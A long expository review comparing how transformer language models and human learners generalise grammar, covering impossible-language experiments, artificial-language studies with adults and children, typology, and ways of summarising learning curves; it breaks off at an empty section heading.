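# Measuring the inductive biases of transformers against those of human language learners

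## What is being compared: inductive bias in transformers and in people

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Every learner has some, because a finite set of examples never settles how to treat an unseen case. Linguists have long used the idea to explain how children arrive at much the same grammar from limited samples of speech. Over the past decade, they and computer scientists have also studied the inductive biases of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of which use a type of neural network called the transformer. If transformers and people have similar biases, the models may help to explain why human languages look as they do, but if their biases differ, a model's fluency in English is weak evidence about how a child acquires it.

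The standard example comes from English questions, and *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) turned it into an experiment on neural networks. Suppose a learner sees many pairs like "The zebra does chuckle" and "Does the zebra chuckle?" At least two rules fit these pairs. A rule based on word position moves the first auxiliary verb (does, do, don't) to the front, while a rule based on phrase structure moves the auxiliary that goes with the main verb. In short sentences like these, both rules move the same word, but they give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The position rule moves "don't" and produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The structure rule treats "your zebras that don't dance" as a constituent, a group of words that grammar handles as one unit, and produces the grammatical question, "Do your zebras that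 don't dance chuckle?" The training pairs don't determine how a learner will handle such a sentence the first time it sees one.

Bayes' rule puts this in a line. The posterior probability of a rule, after the data, is proportional to its likelihood (how probable the rule makes the data) times its prior (how probable the rule was beforehand):

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

Both question rules predict the short pairs equally well, so when one divides one posterior by the other the likelihoods cancel:

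P(structure | data) / P(position | data) = P(structure) / P(position)

A learner whose prior favours structure ten to one will still favour it ten to one after a million short pairs. A single well-formed question about the zebras that don't dance would change that, because the position rule gives it a probability near zero. *How to Shift Bias* distinguishes a preferential bias, which ranks some hypotheses above others, from an exclusive bias, which rules some out. In Bayesian terms, an excluded hypothesis has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Generative linguists have often described the human endowment as close to an exclusive bias. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that the success of neural networks makes softer constraints credible for people too, and they allow that such constraints could be innate and specific to language.

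### How a transformer learns, and why it has no prior to read off

Training begins with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokeniser of GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019 that most of the experiments use, splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". The network converts each token into a list of numbers and usually adds a code for its position in the text. In the next step, called attention, the network computes a weight at each token for every token so far and combines their information in proportion to those weights, so a word forty places back is as directly available as the previous one. After several such layers, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An optimiser compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's connection weights, which start out as random numbers,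 to make that token slightly more probable. This repeats over millions of words.

Surprisal and perplexity measure how well these forecasts match the actual text, and lower values are better for both. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a token with probability one eighth carries three bits of surprisal. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were picking at random from eight equally likely tokens at each step.

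This procedure contains no list of grammars with a probability for each. The training objective scores only predictions, and the weights are numbers with no grammatical labels. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to build a known prior into a network. They sampled thousands of small formal languages (sets of strings that obey an abstract rule) from a Bayesian model that favours simple rules, and tuned the network's starting weights until it learned new languages of this kind quickly. On 56 test languages, the tuned network performed close to the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples.

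In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that this amounts to a prior. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses that continues to penalise bad ones however long learning lasts, whereas favourable starting weights only give the search a good place to begin. When they trained the tuned network beyond its original 6 to 15 passes through the data, its error on test strings rose, most clearly where few of those strings had appeared in training. They also tested the language in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings, the network had a perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings but placed the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, a limit the Bayesian learner does not have. One could reply, with support from a mathematical result, that good starting weights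 and early stopping together act like a prior in favour of nearby solutions, but Well and colleagues point out that the result covers linear regression under assumptions that these networks do not meet.

Researchers therefore have to infer a network's bias from its behaviour. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the direct method, which is to train 5,000 small networks to perfect accuracy on the same data and count how many compute each function. With common settings, simple functions appear much more often than complex ones. Researchers can't do this for a full language model, so they rely on test cases like the zebra question.

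### Where a model's bias comes from

Architectural bias is the part that comes from the network's design. McCoy and colleagues varied two components of recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time. Of the eight combinations that mastered the training task, two favoured the structure rule and six the position rule, though neither component is obviously connected with phrase structure. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue that today's transformers were selected through years of competition on language benchmarks, so their success with language cannot show what an arbitrary learner would manage.

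The optimiser, learning rate and stopping point also contribute to the bias, as does the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one of the recurrent designs, the share of test questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% when only the seed changed, so a single training run is poor evidence about an architecture. The training objective matters too. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues in which a more realistic objective led models to learn the structure rule from the same data that had earlier led recurrent networks to learn the position rule. The tokeniser's effect is easiest to see with rules that involve counting. "Four tokens after the verb" and "four words after the verb" are different places if a word in between, such as "bookshelf", is split into several tokens. Kallini, Papadimitriou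 and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, built a separate test language for each rule.

It is hard to say whether data should count as part of a model's bias. The older definition in *How to Shift Bias* counts everything except the input data, but the text a model has already read shapes the weights from which it starts learning anything new. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models learn most kinds of scrambled English almost as well as real English. Those models had already been extensively pretrained, so the result reflects the text they had read as much as their design.

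### Where a person's bias comes from

An innate bias is a learning preference that people have before any experience of language. It may be specific to language, like the universal grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed, or general, like a preference for simple descriptions that also appears in other kinds of thinking. Memory is another source of bias. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that limited memory makes it hard to connect distant words, and that languages have adapted so that words that predict each other tend to appear close together. This tendency is called information locality.

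Prior experience makes inductive bias hard to isolate in people, as it does in models. Volunteers who learn an invented language in a laboratory already know at least one other language, and the setting and instructions may push them towards one answer. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, note that such experiments show that people have a preference, but not whether it is innate, learned from earlier language, or a product of general learning mechanisms. An adult volunteer is in this respect closer to a pretrained model than to a network with random weights. Infants would be a better comparison for such a network, but raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) observe in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

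### Impossible, implausible and unattested languages

An attested language is one that people speak or have spoken. All others are unattested, many for reasons unrelated to learning, such as migration or chance. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, give the absurd example of an English in which every sentence is said four times. Nobody speaks it, but we can infer little about the mind from its absence.

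A language is typologically implausible if it breaks a strong tendency among the grammars of the world's languages, though people might well be able to learn it. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, overwhelmingly have prepositions, while languages that put the object first tend to have postpositions, the equivalent of saying "the house in". In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built versions of English and Japanese that each violate one such tendency.

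An impossible language is a constructed language whose rules people are thought to be unable to acquire normally. The usual examples have rules that involve counting words. In one language from Kallini and colleagues, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb, and no known language has a rule like this. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, stresses that human grammar readily links separated words when constituents determine the gap, which makes the absence of counting rules remarkable.

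Ziv and colleagues use "impossible" only for violations of innate biases that are specific to language. This definition is clear, but nobody can apply it without already knowing what those biases are. The human evidence is thin. According to *Language Re-generation* (2026), a much-cited study from 1993 concerned a single individual, and most theoretical claims have not been tested systematically. Futrell and Mahowald point out that volunteers in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for a different finding, that the brain recruits different regions for possible and impossible rules. It seems safest to treat "impossible" as a hypothesis about people, which is well supported for some rules by their absence from the world's languages but has barely been tested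 for most.

### The claim of equal facility

The dispute took its present form in 2023, when Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, that people have a universal grammar that limits the languages they can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes the older argument behind this claim, that machinery that equips a learner for certain languages must also make others harder to learn, so a learner without that difficulty presumably lacks the machinery. The experimental support was one 2020 study, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks handled grammar almost as accurately in bizarrely altered English as in ordinary English.

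Taken literally, the claim cannot hold for every impossible language. It predicts that two copies of a model, one trained on a real language and the other on an impossible version with the same content, will improve at the same rate and finish at the same level, whichever impossible version is used. But putting the words of each sentence in random order makes them harder for any learner to predict. Chemla and Nefdt add that no learner treats all languages alike.

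Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, make a narrower argument. They count it against language models, as models of people, that they learn several orderly impossible languages about as easily as English. They give no weight to trouble with random or very complex languages, because every theory predicts it. Their claim is more testable, but one orderly impossible language learned without extra effort weakens the case for the models, and difficulty with many others may not restore it. Futrell and Mahowald reject this standard because a learner can share some human biases, and be informative about them, without sharing all of them. Experimental results have so far been mixed. Kallini and colleagues found that altered English was harder for GPT-2 to learn than ordinary English, while Ziv and colleagues found mostly no difference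 between altered and unaltered versions of nine languages.

Ziv and colleagues argue that if language models do not separate possible from impossible languages, they are poor models of human linguistic cognition. If they do, the argument continues, the case for innate, language-specific biases in people weakens, because the models have none built in. This second inference is less secure than the first, because if engineers selected transformers for their success with language, the design may already include some bias that favors language.

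### What a comparison needs

Researchers need a shared task to compare transformers with people, because people do not produce perplexities. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld therefore started from an experiment in which people learn phrases with one modifier each and must then put two modifiers in order. They trained transformers on 100 million tokens of English from which they had removed noun phrases with several modifiers. In 70 to 76% of cases, the models gave a higher probability to orders like "two fluffy dogs" than to orders like "fluffy two dogs". The two tasks still match only loosely, since the people were learning a miniature language and the models a large part of English.

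Comparing the two learners also requires a common scale. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even among models there is no agreed measure of learnability, meaning how much data or training a learner needs to reach a given level on a given language. Kallini and Potts add that a model has no built-in point at which it counts as having learned a language, and they suspect that human learning is just as gradual. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) measures accuracy against the number of words received, which is one workable scale. On binding, the rules for what words like "him" and "himself" can refer to, models beat chance after about 10 million words, as four-year-olds do. The models then level off near 75% even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by the age of six.

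The argument from a measured difficulty to a bias is the hardest to supply. A gap in perplexity between two languages may come from the architecture, but also from the tokeniser, an unlucky seed, or one language being less predictable. Drawing conclusions about people from the model takes a further step, and Kallini and Potts call for explicit "linking hypotheses" to justify it. Information locality is an example of why these are needed. Someya and colleagues found that transformers, too, learn a language less well when nearby words are poor guides to the next one. The leading explanation for locality in people is limited memory, but a transformer has near-perfect access to everything in its context, so the same preference may have a different cause.

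## How the biases of human learners are measured

To find out which patterns people favour, psychologists and linguists invent small languages, teach them to volunteers, and see what the volunteers do with phrases that the lessons left out. Researchers call this artificial language learning. A session usually takes between fifteen minutes and an hour, and the language may have five or ten words. Unlike ordinary speech, this method gives researchers a complete record of what each learner has heard.

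The extrapolation design uses this control as the zebra question does. Volunteers first learn some nouns and then short phrases that fit two different rules. The experimenter withholds every phrase that would distinguish the rules. After a quiz on the taught material, the volunteers choose or produce phrases of the withheld kind. They get no feedback on these, because the lessons left the answer open. If most volunteers favor the same rule, the lessons cannot explain the preference, so the volunteers must have brought it with them.

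### Which modifier stands closest to the noun

Culbertson and Adger (2014), in *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, used this design to study how people order the words that modify a noun. They taught English-speaking adults, recruited online, a language with English words but with the modifier after the noun. Medical Xpress (2014) gives "town one" and "wagon full" as examples of the training phrases, which never had more than one modifier. The volunteers then saw longer English phrases, such as "four blue cars", and chose among four translations. "Cars four blue" keeps the English sequence of modifiers, while "cars blue four" reverses it but keeps "blue" next to "cars". Volunteers mostly chose phrases like "cars blue four". They showed the same kind of preference with demonstratives (words like "this" and "those"), and it was strongest when a phrase combined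 a demonstrative with an adjective.

Many linguists would explain this by constituents. In "these two red cars", "red cars" forms a unit, "two" combines with that unit, and "these" combines with the result. When all three modifiers are on the same side of the noun, keeping these units together puts the adjective closest to the noun and the demonstrative furthest from it. English does this, and so does Thai, with its equivalent of "cars red two these". Of the 24 possible orders of the four words, these two are among the most common in the world's languages.

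Martin, Abels and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Do learners' word order preferences reflect hierarchical language structure?* that the volunteers could instead have solved the task by reading the English backwards. Someone with no knowledge of constituents could reverse "red shoe" to get the correct "shoe red", and "this red shoe" to get "shoe red this". Martin and colleagues therefore invented new words, presented them as a language from rural Southeast Asia, and used pictures in place of written English phrases. In their first experiment the only noun meant "feather", and the 62 people whose data they analysed showed no preference. Some of these people had not understood the constantly repeated noun, and some had taken it for a word like "the", so they may not have learned noun phrases. The second experiment had three nouns. The 26 people who learned adjectives and demonstratives preferred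 the equivalent of "mug red this" to "mug this red", but the 34 who learned adjectives and numerals had no preference between "mugs red two" and "mugs two red". Part of the original result may therefore have come from reading backwards.

The preference could also come from English, since English speakers have heard the adjective next to the noun all their lives. Thai speakers show the same preference in experiments, but Thai also puts the adjective closest to the noun. In *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order*, Martin, Adger and colleagues (2024) tested people who speak only Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language of rural Kenya that puts demonstratives closer to the noun than adjectives. They still made the same kind of choice as English speakers. This is the best evidence so far that the preference does not simply copy the order of the learner's own language.

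Another experiment with Kîîtharaka speakers, by contrast, cast doubt on a proposed universal bias. The world's languages use suffixes more than prefixes, and one explanation is that people everywhere find two words more alike when they differ at the end than when they differ at the beginning. Martin and Culbertson (2020) found that 51 English speakers judged words this way, but 72 speakers of Kîîtharaka, which relies heavily on prefixes, found words more alike when they differed at the beginning. The English speakers may have learned their bias from English.

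Children have had less time to form such habits. Tal, Bartha and Culbertson (2025), in *Developmental evidence for sensitivity to hierarchical structure in the noun phrase*, taught English-speaking five- and six-year-olds a language of icons, in which a feather icon followed by an icon for red described a red feather. Of 107 children, 90 learned the order well enough to go on to 12 questions with two modifiers. These children preferred to keep the adjective next to the noun, whether the other modifier was a numeral or a demonstrative. When the phrase combined a numeral with a demonstrative, their choices did not differ from chance. Tal and colleagues suspect that this was because their instructions explained the pointing icons as "close" and "far" instead of "this" and "that". The children differ from adults, whose preference is weakest when the phrase combines an adjective with a numeral.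 Martin, Holtz and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for the influence of structure and meaning on linear order*, suggested that adults care less about this pair because the two modifiers are neighbours in the structure of the noun phrase. That explanation does not easily carry over to the children.

The preference may not be specific to words. *With or Without a System* describes experiments in which hearing people who know no sign language use gestures to convey objects and their properties. They tend to put the gesture for a property like "striped" closer to the gesture for the object than they put the gesture for its location. One proposal, which Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trace to a 2020 study, is that people keep track of which words occur together. Adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives are, so learners may place strongly associated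 words side by side, as information locality would predict. If so, the preference would depend a good deal on experience, and Medical Xpress went too far when it presented the 2014 result as evidence of "an innate sense of language structure".

### Inconsistent lessons and harmonic order

A second way to expose a bias is to give learners contradictory evidence. If a teacher puts the adjective after the noun in three phrases out of four and before it in the rest, a learner can either reproduce the mixture or settle on one order, which is called regularisation. Researchers look at which orders learners settle on.

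Much of this work concerns harmonic order, in which the noun comes either before all its modifiers or after all of them. The table shows how many languages in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammars, have each combination.

| Position of the modifiers | Example with English words | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Both after the noun (harmonic) | cars blue, cars two | 443 (52%) |
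| Both before the noun (harmonic) | blue cars, two cars | 227 (27%) |
| Adjective after, numeral before | cars blue, two cars | 149 (17%) |
| Adjective before, numeral after | blue cars, cars two | 32 (4%) |

In 2012 Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre taught adults languages in which 70% of phrases followed one of these patterns and 30% had the opposite order. Adults who had heard a mostly harmonic language used its main order even more often, in about 80% of their own phrases. Those who had heard a mostly non-harmonic language often shifted towards harmonic orders, especially if their language put adjectives before the noun and numerals after it, the rarest pattern in the database.

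Culbertson and Newport (2015), in *Harmonic biases in child learners*, adapted the experiment for 48 English-speaking children aged six and seven. In two 25-minute sessions on consecutive days, a cartoon alien described pictures of invented objects with phrases like "nerka bluth", meaning a blue nerka. Three quarters of the phrases followed the pattern assigned to the child and a quarter reversed it unpredictably. When the children described pictures themselves, 40 mostly used a harmonic pattern, 7 mostly used a non-harmonic one, and one had no clear preference. Half of the children had heard a mostly harmonic language, so the other 24 provide better evidence of a bias. At least 16 of them switched to a harmonic pattern, usually by moving the numerals to the side where they had heard most of the adjectives. Children used their preferred pattern about 85% of the time, so some were using an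 order almost consistently after hearing it in only a quarter of phrases.

Several children who had heard mostly English-like phrases switched to putting both adjectives and numerals after the noun, and none switched in the other direction, so the children were not just following English word order. Their preference for harmonic patterns, which put adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun, might still have come from English. But French- and Hebrew-speaking children, whose languages usually separate the two, also preferred harmonic patterns in later experiments.

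It is less clear what regularisation reveals. One common view is that children have a general dislike of unpredictable variation. Perkins and Hunter (2026) instead propose that a learner assumes some of what it hears is noise from processes it has yet to work out, and looks for a simpler grammar behind the rest. Both accounts reproduce children's behaviour in a typical artificial language experiment, but when Perkins and Hunter applied them to two problems from ordinary language acquisition, basic word order and case marking, only the noise account succeeded. On the noise account, a preference for harmony would have to come from the set of grammars the learner considers.

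In *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, Culbertson and Newport (2017) taught 34 adults and 45 children languages with no inconsistency, in which every phrase followed the same non-harmonic pattern. The adults reproduced the pattern perfectly. Almost all of the four- and five-year-olds, and about half of the six- and seven-year-olds, changed the language into a harmonic one, using orders they had never heard. Children who made the change were as likely to put the modifiers after the noun as before it.

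*Language structure reflects biases in pattern learning across domains and modalities* describes a well-known theory that children are born ready to choose a single order, heads first or heads last, for the whole language. Culbertson and Newport suggest a less language-specific explanation, a general preference for simplicity. This would favour harmony because a harmonic grammar needs one rule for all modifiers, while a non-harmonic grammar needs a separate rule for each type. They also raise the possibility that very young children do not yet treat adjectives and numerals as different kinds of word. In that case, the children would have been applying one rule to one category, and the result would provide little evidence about harmony between categories.

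### Teaching people rules that no language has

In ease-of-learning experiments, each group of learners gets clear evidence for a different rule, and researchers compare how fast or how well the groups learn. Of the experimental designs used with people, this is the closest to training language models on altered languages. *Are Human Learners Capable of Learning Arbitrary Language Structures* reports such an experiment on sound patterns. Even when the examples ruled out any natural alternative, people did not learn phonetically unnatural patterns in the same way, or to the same degree, as natural ones. Such a gap can come from a bias against rules that take many features to state, or from a bias against rules that have no basis in how people pronounce and hear speech. To tell these biases apart, researchers have to match the rules for complexity, and the same problem arises with language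 models.

The best-known experiment on impossible grammar is a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso, Moro and colleagues, *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*. Adult German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same vocabulary. In the false Italian, a speaker negated a sentence by putting "no" after the third word, as in "Paolo eats the no pear", and formed a question by reversing the order of all the words. The indefinite article took its gender from the last noun in the sentence, even if the article belonged to a different noun. The false Japanese also had rules that depended on counting words. The volunteers then judged whether new sentences followed the rules while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

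The volunteers learned the false Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real Italian. But activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, rose as they got better at the real rules and not as they got better at the false ones. Moro and others take this as a sign that people use different mental processes to learn impossible rules, treating them as puzzles. That is a reasonable reading, but the volunteers had also spent decades speaking German, in which grammar depends on constituents and never on counting words. Broca's area might have responded to the real rules because they resembled what the volunteers already knew. The accuracy scores also don't support calling the false rules impossible, if that means people cannot learn them or find them much harder to learn.

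A case study by Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), *Learning the Impossible*, had a different outcome. Its subject, Christopher, scored poorly on tests of non-verbal intelligence and needed help with everyday life, but had some command of more than fifteen languages. The researchers taught him Epun, an invented language that mixed ordinary rules with unnatural ones. For example, a speaker of Epun made a sentence emphatic by adding an ending to its third word. Smith and Tsimpli expected that Christopher, who had a remarkable gift for languages but little general problem-solving ability, would not learn this rule, and he never did. They expected a comparison group of students to work it out as a puzzle, but the students failed too. Smith later suggested that the students did not think of counting because the task looked like language learning. Epun also had a rule that made sentences negative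 by changing the word order, without any word for "not". This rule is unnatural but depends on sentence structure, and Christopher had more trouble with it than the students did.

Christopher's failure fits the idea that the language faculty cannot handle counting rules, but he is one person with a very unusual mind. The students' failure is harder to reconcile with the German volunteers' success at a very similar rule. Presumably the outcome depends on the rule, how it is taught, and what learners think the task is.

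### Why these experiments do not isolate an innate bias

Even the youngest child in these studies had heard English for four years. Testing speakers of different languages helps rule out an influence only if it differs between those languages. English and Kîîtharaka order their modifiers differently, but speakers of both have learned that colours belong to objects and that pointing depends on where the speaker stands. A preference found in all people could therefore come from shared experience rather than be innate.

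Adults can also reason about the task, as the problem of reading backwards shows. Researchers can discourage particular strategies, but they cannot stop people from looking for one. Young children are less likely to use deliberate strategies, but their answers depend more on what they remember. In the 2017 experiment on harmony, four- and five-year-olds who knew the vocabulary better were more likely to keep the word order they had been taught. Some of the change to harmonic order may therefore have come from children filling gaps in their memory with the simplest rule available.

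The amount of evidence also matters. Before the final test, those children had heard 96 phrases of two words each. With so little evidence, even a mild preference can determine a child's answer, whereas a child growing up with French hears enough examples to learn its non-harmonic order easily. Culbertson and Newport make this point themselves, and argue that French-learning children may have a strong bias that never shows in their speech. But comparing learnability requires knowing how much evidence it would take to overcome the bias, which an experiment with 96 phrases cannot establish.

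### Typology as a substitute

Many impossible and implausible languages have never been taught to anyone, so researchers often use typology instead, assuming that patterns rare among the world's languages are hard for people to learn. The results on harmony give this assumption some support, since learners prefer the kind of order that almost 80% of languages in the atlas have.

However, the match is poor in the details. Languages that put the adjective after the noun and the numeral before it are more than four times as common as languages that do the reverse, but children treated the two patterns much alike in both of Culbertson and Newport's experiments. Counting languages also overstates the evidence. French, Spanish and Italian share their usual order of adjectives and numerals partly because they all descend from Latin, so they are closer to one observation than to three, and neighbouring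 languages borrow from each other. A version of English in which every sentence was said four times would be easy to learn but tiring to use, so how common a pattern is also depends on how well it suits communication.

A small calculation illustrates how little the counts reveal about learning. Suppose that in each generation a fraction *a* of non-harmonic languages becomes harmonic and a fraction *b* of harmonic languages becomes non-harmonic. Over time the two flows balance, and the share of harmonic languages settles at

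share of harmonic languages = a / (a + b)

If *a* is 4 in 1,000 and *b* is 1 in 1,000, the share is 80%, close to the real figure. It is also 80% if both rates are ten times higher, so a bias too weak to notice in any one child could produce the same distribution as a strong one. The formula also doesn't depend on why languages change, which might be because of children's errors, contact between peoples or the habits of adult speakers. *A Simple Explanation for Harmonic Word Order* attributes harmony to how often speakers use different orders, and its proposal is also compatible with the laboratory results.

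Typology is better evidence when a pattern has almost no exceptions. In *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, Elsner and Black consider the sceptical view that all sorts of languages might be equally learnable and history merely happens to produce some more often. They find this plausible for some facts about sounds but not for locality, the tendency of sound rules to depend on nearby sounds. About 94% of the sound rules in one large database need only a short window of neighbouring sounds. They concede that the effects of historical change are hard to weigh, but think it could conceivably have given learners at least ambiguous evidence for long-distance rules that no known language has. People in experiments also prefer to apply new sound rules as locally as possible, so typology and learning experiments support each other on locality.

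### How much language children hear

Estimates from day-long home recordings suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child has heard 8 to 28 million words by age four and at most about 100 million by early adolescence. The largest language models now train on about 30 trillion words, 300,000 times that 100 million.

For this reason, experiments on learning biases often use small models and about 100 million words of text, but this matches children's input only in quantity. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, for example, set their models to make 40 passes over the same 100 million tokens, while children do not hear all their parents' speech repeated in this way. The text came from Wikipedia, whereas children hear much shorter and more repetitive sentences, in situations that help explain what the words mean.

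## What a learning curve measures

A learning curve plots a model's error on new text against the amount of training. Researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number to decide which of two languages a model learns more easily, but which language appears easier can depend on the number they choose.

In an invented example, one model reads 4,000 tokens of language A, and an identical model reads 4,000 tokens of language B. Each model predicts every token before training on it. The table gives each model's loss, measured as average surprisal in bits, over each block of 1,000 tokens.

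| Block | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The losses are lower on B at first and lower on A by the end.

### Five ways to summarise a curve

The simplest summary is the perplexity at a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in training. If L(t) is the average loss in bits at checkpoint t, then

perplexity(t) = 2^L(t)

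B looks easier in the first block, where perplexity is 64 on A and 55.7 on B, but A looks easier in the last, where it is 9.2 on A and 11.3 on B. The gap at any one checkpoint also depends on model size. Jia and colleagues found that as models grow, the gap between ordinary and reversed English shrinks, to under 3% at 14 billion parameters, while the gap between ordinary and randomly shuffled English widens.

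Perplexity is exponential in loss, so equal gaps in perplexity do not mean equal gaps in loss. An extra 0.1 bits of loss raises any perplexity by about 7%, which is 1.4 points at a perplexity of 20 and 72 points at 1,000. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, report both loss and perplexity and consider this more objective than reporting perplexity alone. But on the same text, each can be calculated from the other, so the second number adds no evidence.

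A researcher who doesn't want to choose a checkpoint can take the lowest perplexity reached:

lowest perplexity = min over t of 2^L(t)

The lowest perplexity on a learning curve is the best result the model reached during training, and Ziv and colleagues use it to compare nine languages and their altered versions. It ignores speed, so a model that reaches its lowest perplexity of 20 after 100 steps scores the same as one that reaches it after 3,000. If the curve is still falling when training stops, the lowest value is the last one, and a longer run would change it.

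Speed is what the threshold measure captures. For a chosen loss c, it records the earliest point at which the model does at least that well:

T(c) = smallest t for which L(t) ≤ c

The number of training blocks a model needs to reach a threshold c comes closest to the everyday sense of learnability, but the result depends on c. With a threshold of 5.9 bits, the model of B reaches it in the first block and the model of A in the second. With 3.7 bits, A takes three blocks and B takes four. With 3.3 bits, A takes four blocks and B would never reach the threshold, however long the training, because B is too unpredictable for any model to score that low. According to *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026), theorists often count the samples a learner needs to converge, while experimenters tend to use the area under the curve.

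The area adds up the whole curve, with each reading weighted by the stretch of training it stands for:

area = Σ L(t_i) × (t_{i+1} − t_i)

The area under the curve is 17,300 for A and 17,600 for B, so A looks easier. A small area can come from a fast start or a good finish, and the total doesn't distinguish them. Whether A or B looks easier also depends on when the experimenter stops. After two blocks, B has the smaller area, 10,300 to A's 10,500.

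Ziv and colleagues also use the mean difference between two curves:

mean difference = (1/N) × Σ (B_i − M_i)

Here B_i is the i-th reading on the attested language (the baseline), M_i is the matching reading on the altered language, and N is the number of readings. A negative result favours the attested language. If the readings are evenly spaced, the result is the difference between the areas under the two learning curves divided by the length of training.

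Suppose A is the attested language and B the altered one. In bits, the four differences are 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.075, so the attested language looks easier. In perplexity, the differences are 8.3, 0, −1.8 and −2.1. Their mean is about +1.1, so the altered language looks easier. The sign changes because perplexities are highest early in training, which gives the first readings most of the weight. Ziv and colleagues apply the formula to perplexities. They also take a positive mean to show that the attested language's curve consistently lies above the altered language's or coincides with it, but here it lies above only in the first block.

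None of these formulas accounts for chance differences between runs. Thirty readings from one model share the same starting weights and order of examples, so they are not independent. Wang and Ma trained one model per condition and acknowledge that this rules out formal statistical inference.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis commonly shows training steps, unique tokens or repeated passes over the data, and the choice changes what the curve measures. A step is one update of the model's weights. The batch size determines how much text each step covers, and the learning rate affects how far the weights move. A curve over steps therefore shows how quickly a particular optimiser, with particular settings, fits the language.

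A curve over unique tokens shows how much evidence a learner needs, which is what people usually ask about children. A curve over repeated passes through a fixed text shows how much the learner gains by rereading and when it begins to memorise. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) measures difficulty by how the loss declines over repeated passes as a network learns to produce word forms from grammatical features. Repetition is reasonable there, because speakers meet the same few forms repeatedly, but it is harder to justify for whole sentences.

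Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 3,000 batches of 512 sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long, on a corpus of 90 million tokens. If the sequences were full length, the model went through the corpus about 17 times, and only the first of the 30 perplexity readings fell within the first pass. In that case, their learning curves would mostly reflect how well the model learns from text it has already seen.

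Researchers can directly measure how much data a model needs by training separate models on samples of increasing size, each until its error on held-out text stops falling. This takes more compute than saving checkpoints from one run. But a checkpoint halfway through a run is a poor substitute for a model trained fully on half the data, since the optimiser may still be taking large steps at that point.

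Scores per token depend on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose a sentence has a total surprisal of 30 bits. If the tokeniser splits it into 5 tokens, the average is 6 bits per token and the perplexity is 64. If it splits it into 10, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends scores per character, byte or meaningful word part. These units also have problems. For example, the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese character, so the same number of bytes holds different amounts of content in different languages.

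For a question about a single rule, the most useful unit may be the number of times the rule appears. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) mixed two kinds of string in one artificial language. One kind consisted only of a's, which transformers learn easily, and the other contained an odd number of b's, which they learn with difficulty. If the a-strings are rare, a model may do badly on them, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they are the harder kind. Changing the mixture also changes the typical length of the strings, which may itself affect learning.

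Snæbjarnarson and colleagues changed the sampling procedure to fix exactly how many times a pattern appeared, without favouring languages in which it is naturally common or rare. The results differed from those of ordinary sampling in all three experiments, and in one the trend reversed. On the odd-b strings, the transformer's error levelled off as the number of examples grew, while the error of an older recurrent network fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Measuring error at only one point on the curve would not have revealed this plateau.

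### Excess loss

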